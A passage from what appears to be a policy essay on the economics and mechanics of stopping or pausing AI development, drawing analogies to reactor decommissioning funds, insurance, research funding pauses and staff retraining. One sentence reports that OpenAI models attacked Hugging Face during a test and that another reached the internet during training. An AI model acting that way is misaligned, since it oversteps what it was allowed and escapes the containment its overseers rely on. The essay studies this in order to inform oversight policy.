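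American reactor owners have to save for the cost of stopping by paying into a fund for dismantling the plant, although the fund may not be full when they need it. Vermont Yankee's fund held a little over half the estimated cost when the plant closed in 2014. Such a fund can make stopping the cheaper choice, but only if the funder can't get the money back by finishing. If a project needs another 500, will be worth 450 and would cost 80 to stop, its funder loses 50 by finishing and 80 by stopping. If the 80 is already in a fund that the funder can never take back, stopping costs nothing more, while finishing still loses 50.

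If an AI developer stopped, much of the cost would be payments for computing it no longer used. Six weeks of payments at the rate Anthropic owes for the year to September 2027 come to about $8.2 billion. Anthropic's delay costs less than that because it is using the machines for other work. One test of such a fund would be whether it covered these bills when a developer stopped.

Compulsory insurance reduced leaks from Michigan's fuel tanks, but it would be harder to arrange for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers, including AIG, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. If a government required coverage that nobody would sell, the requirement would amount to a ban. If insurers did sell it, regulators could check whether safer developers paid less and whether accidents became less common.

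Governments can also attach safety conditions to their funding. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It let some projects resume early and ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review of each risky proposal. The pause did not bind laboratories with private or foreign funding, so anyone evaluating it would have to check whether work moved there. The government would gain little power over AI developers by attaching conditions to today's small Pentagon contracts, but much more by attaching them to a rescue or a large loan guarantee.

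Staff are easier to persuade if they have other work to go to. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), and about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less willing to go. But these were only stated intentions, and the grants may have gone to people who were less likely to leave anyway. Anthropic's staff can move to safety work without changing employer or giving up their shares, which should make the change much easier. Counting how many of those who move are still doing safety work a year later would be a simple check.

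### Where AI differs from reactors and airliners

Unlike an unfueled reactor or an unbuilt airliner, an AI model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another reached the internet during training. Cancelling a release therefore leaves much of the danger in place, and an effective stop has to cover training and use inside the company. Waiting periods do this in part. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would not require judging whether each new model is dangerous.

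A trained model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy. A developer can store these files for a year without deterioration or a maintenance crew, so a temporary stop is cheaper than it was for a reactor. A permanent stop is harder, because if someone steals or publishes the files, the model will still exist after the developer closes its project. Anthropic has moved sensitive training to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such security has to come before any decision to stop, because it has no effect on copies that have already been stolen or published.

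AI work can also move quickly to other firms and countries. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Closing Superphénix ended the risk to French people of an accident there, whatever Russia did with its own breeders. But if one country stops developing a dangerous AI model, a similar model from abroad can still harm its people.

Finally, demand for AI is growing, whereas American utilities cancelled reactors largely because demand for electricity fell short of their expectations. Customers could keep using existing models during a pause in training, so a developer would not immediately lose its income. But Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from its newest models. A six-week delay would leave most of that income intact, but a developer that stopped alone for a year could lose many customers to competitors with newer models.
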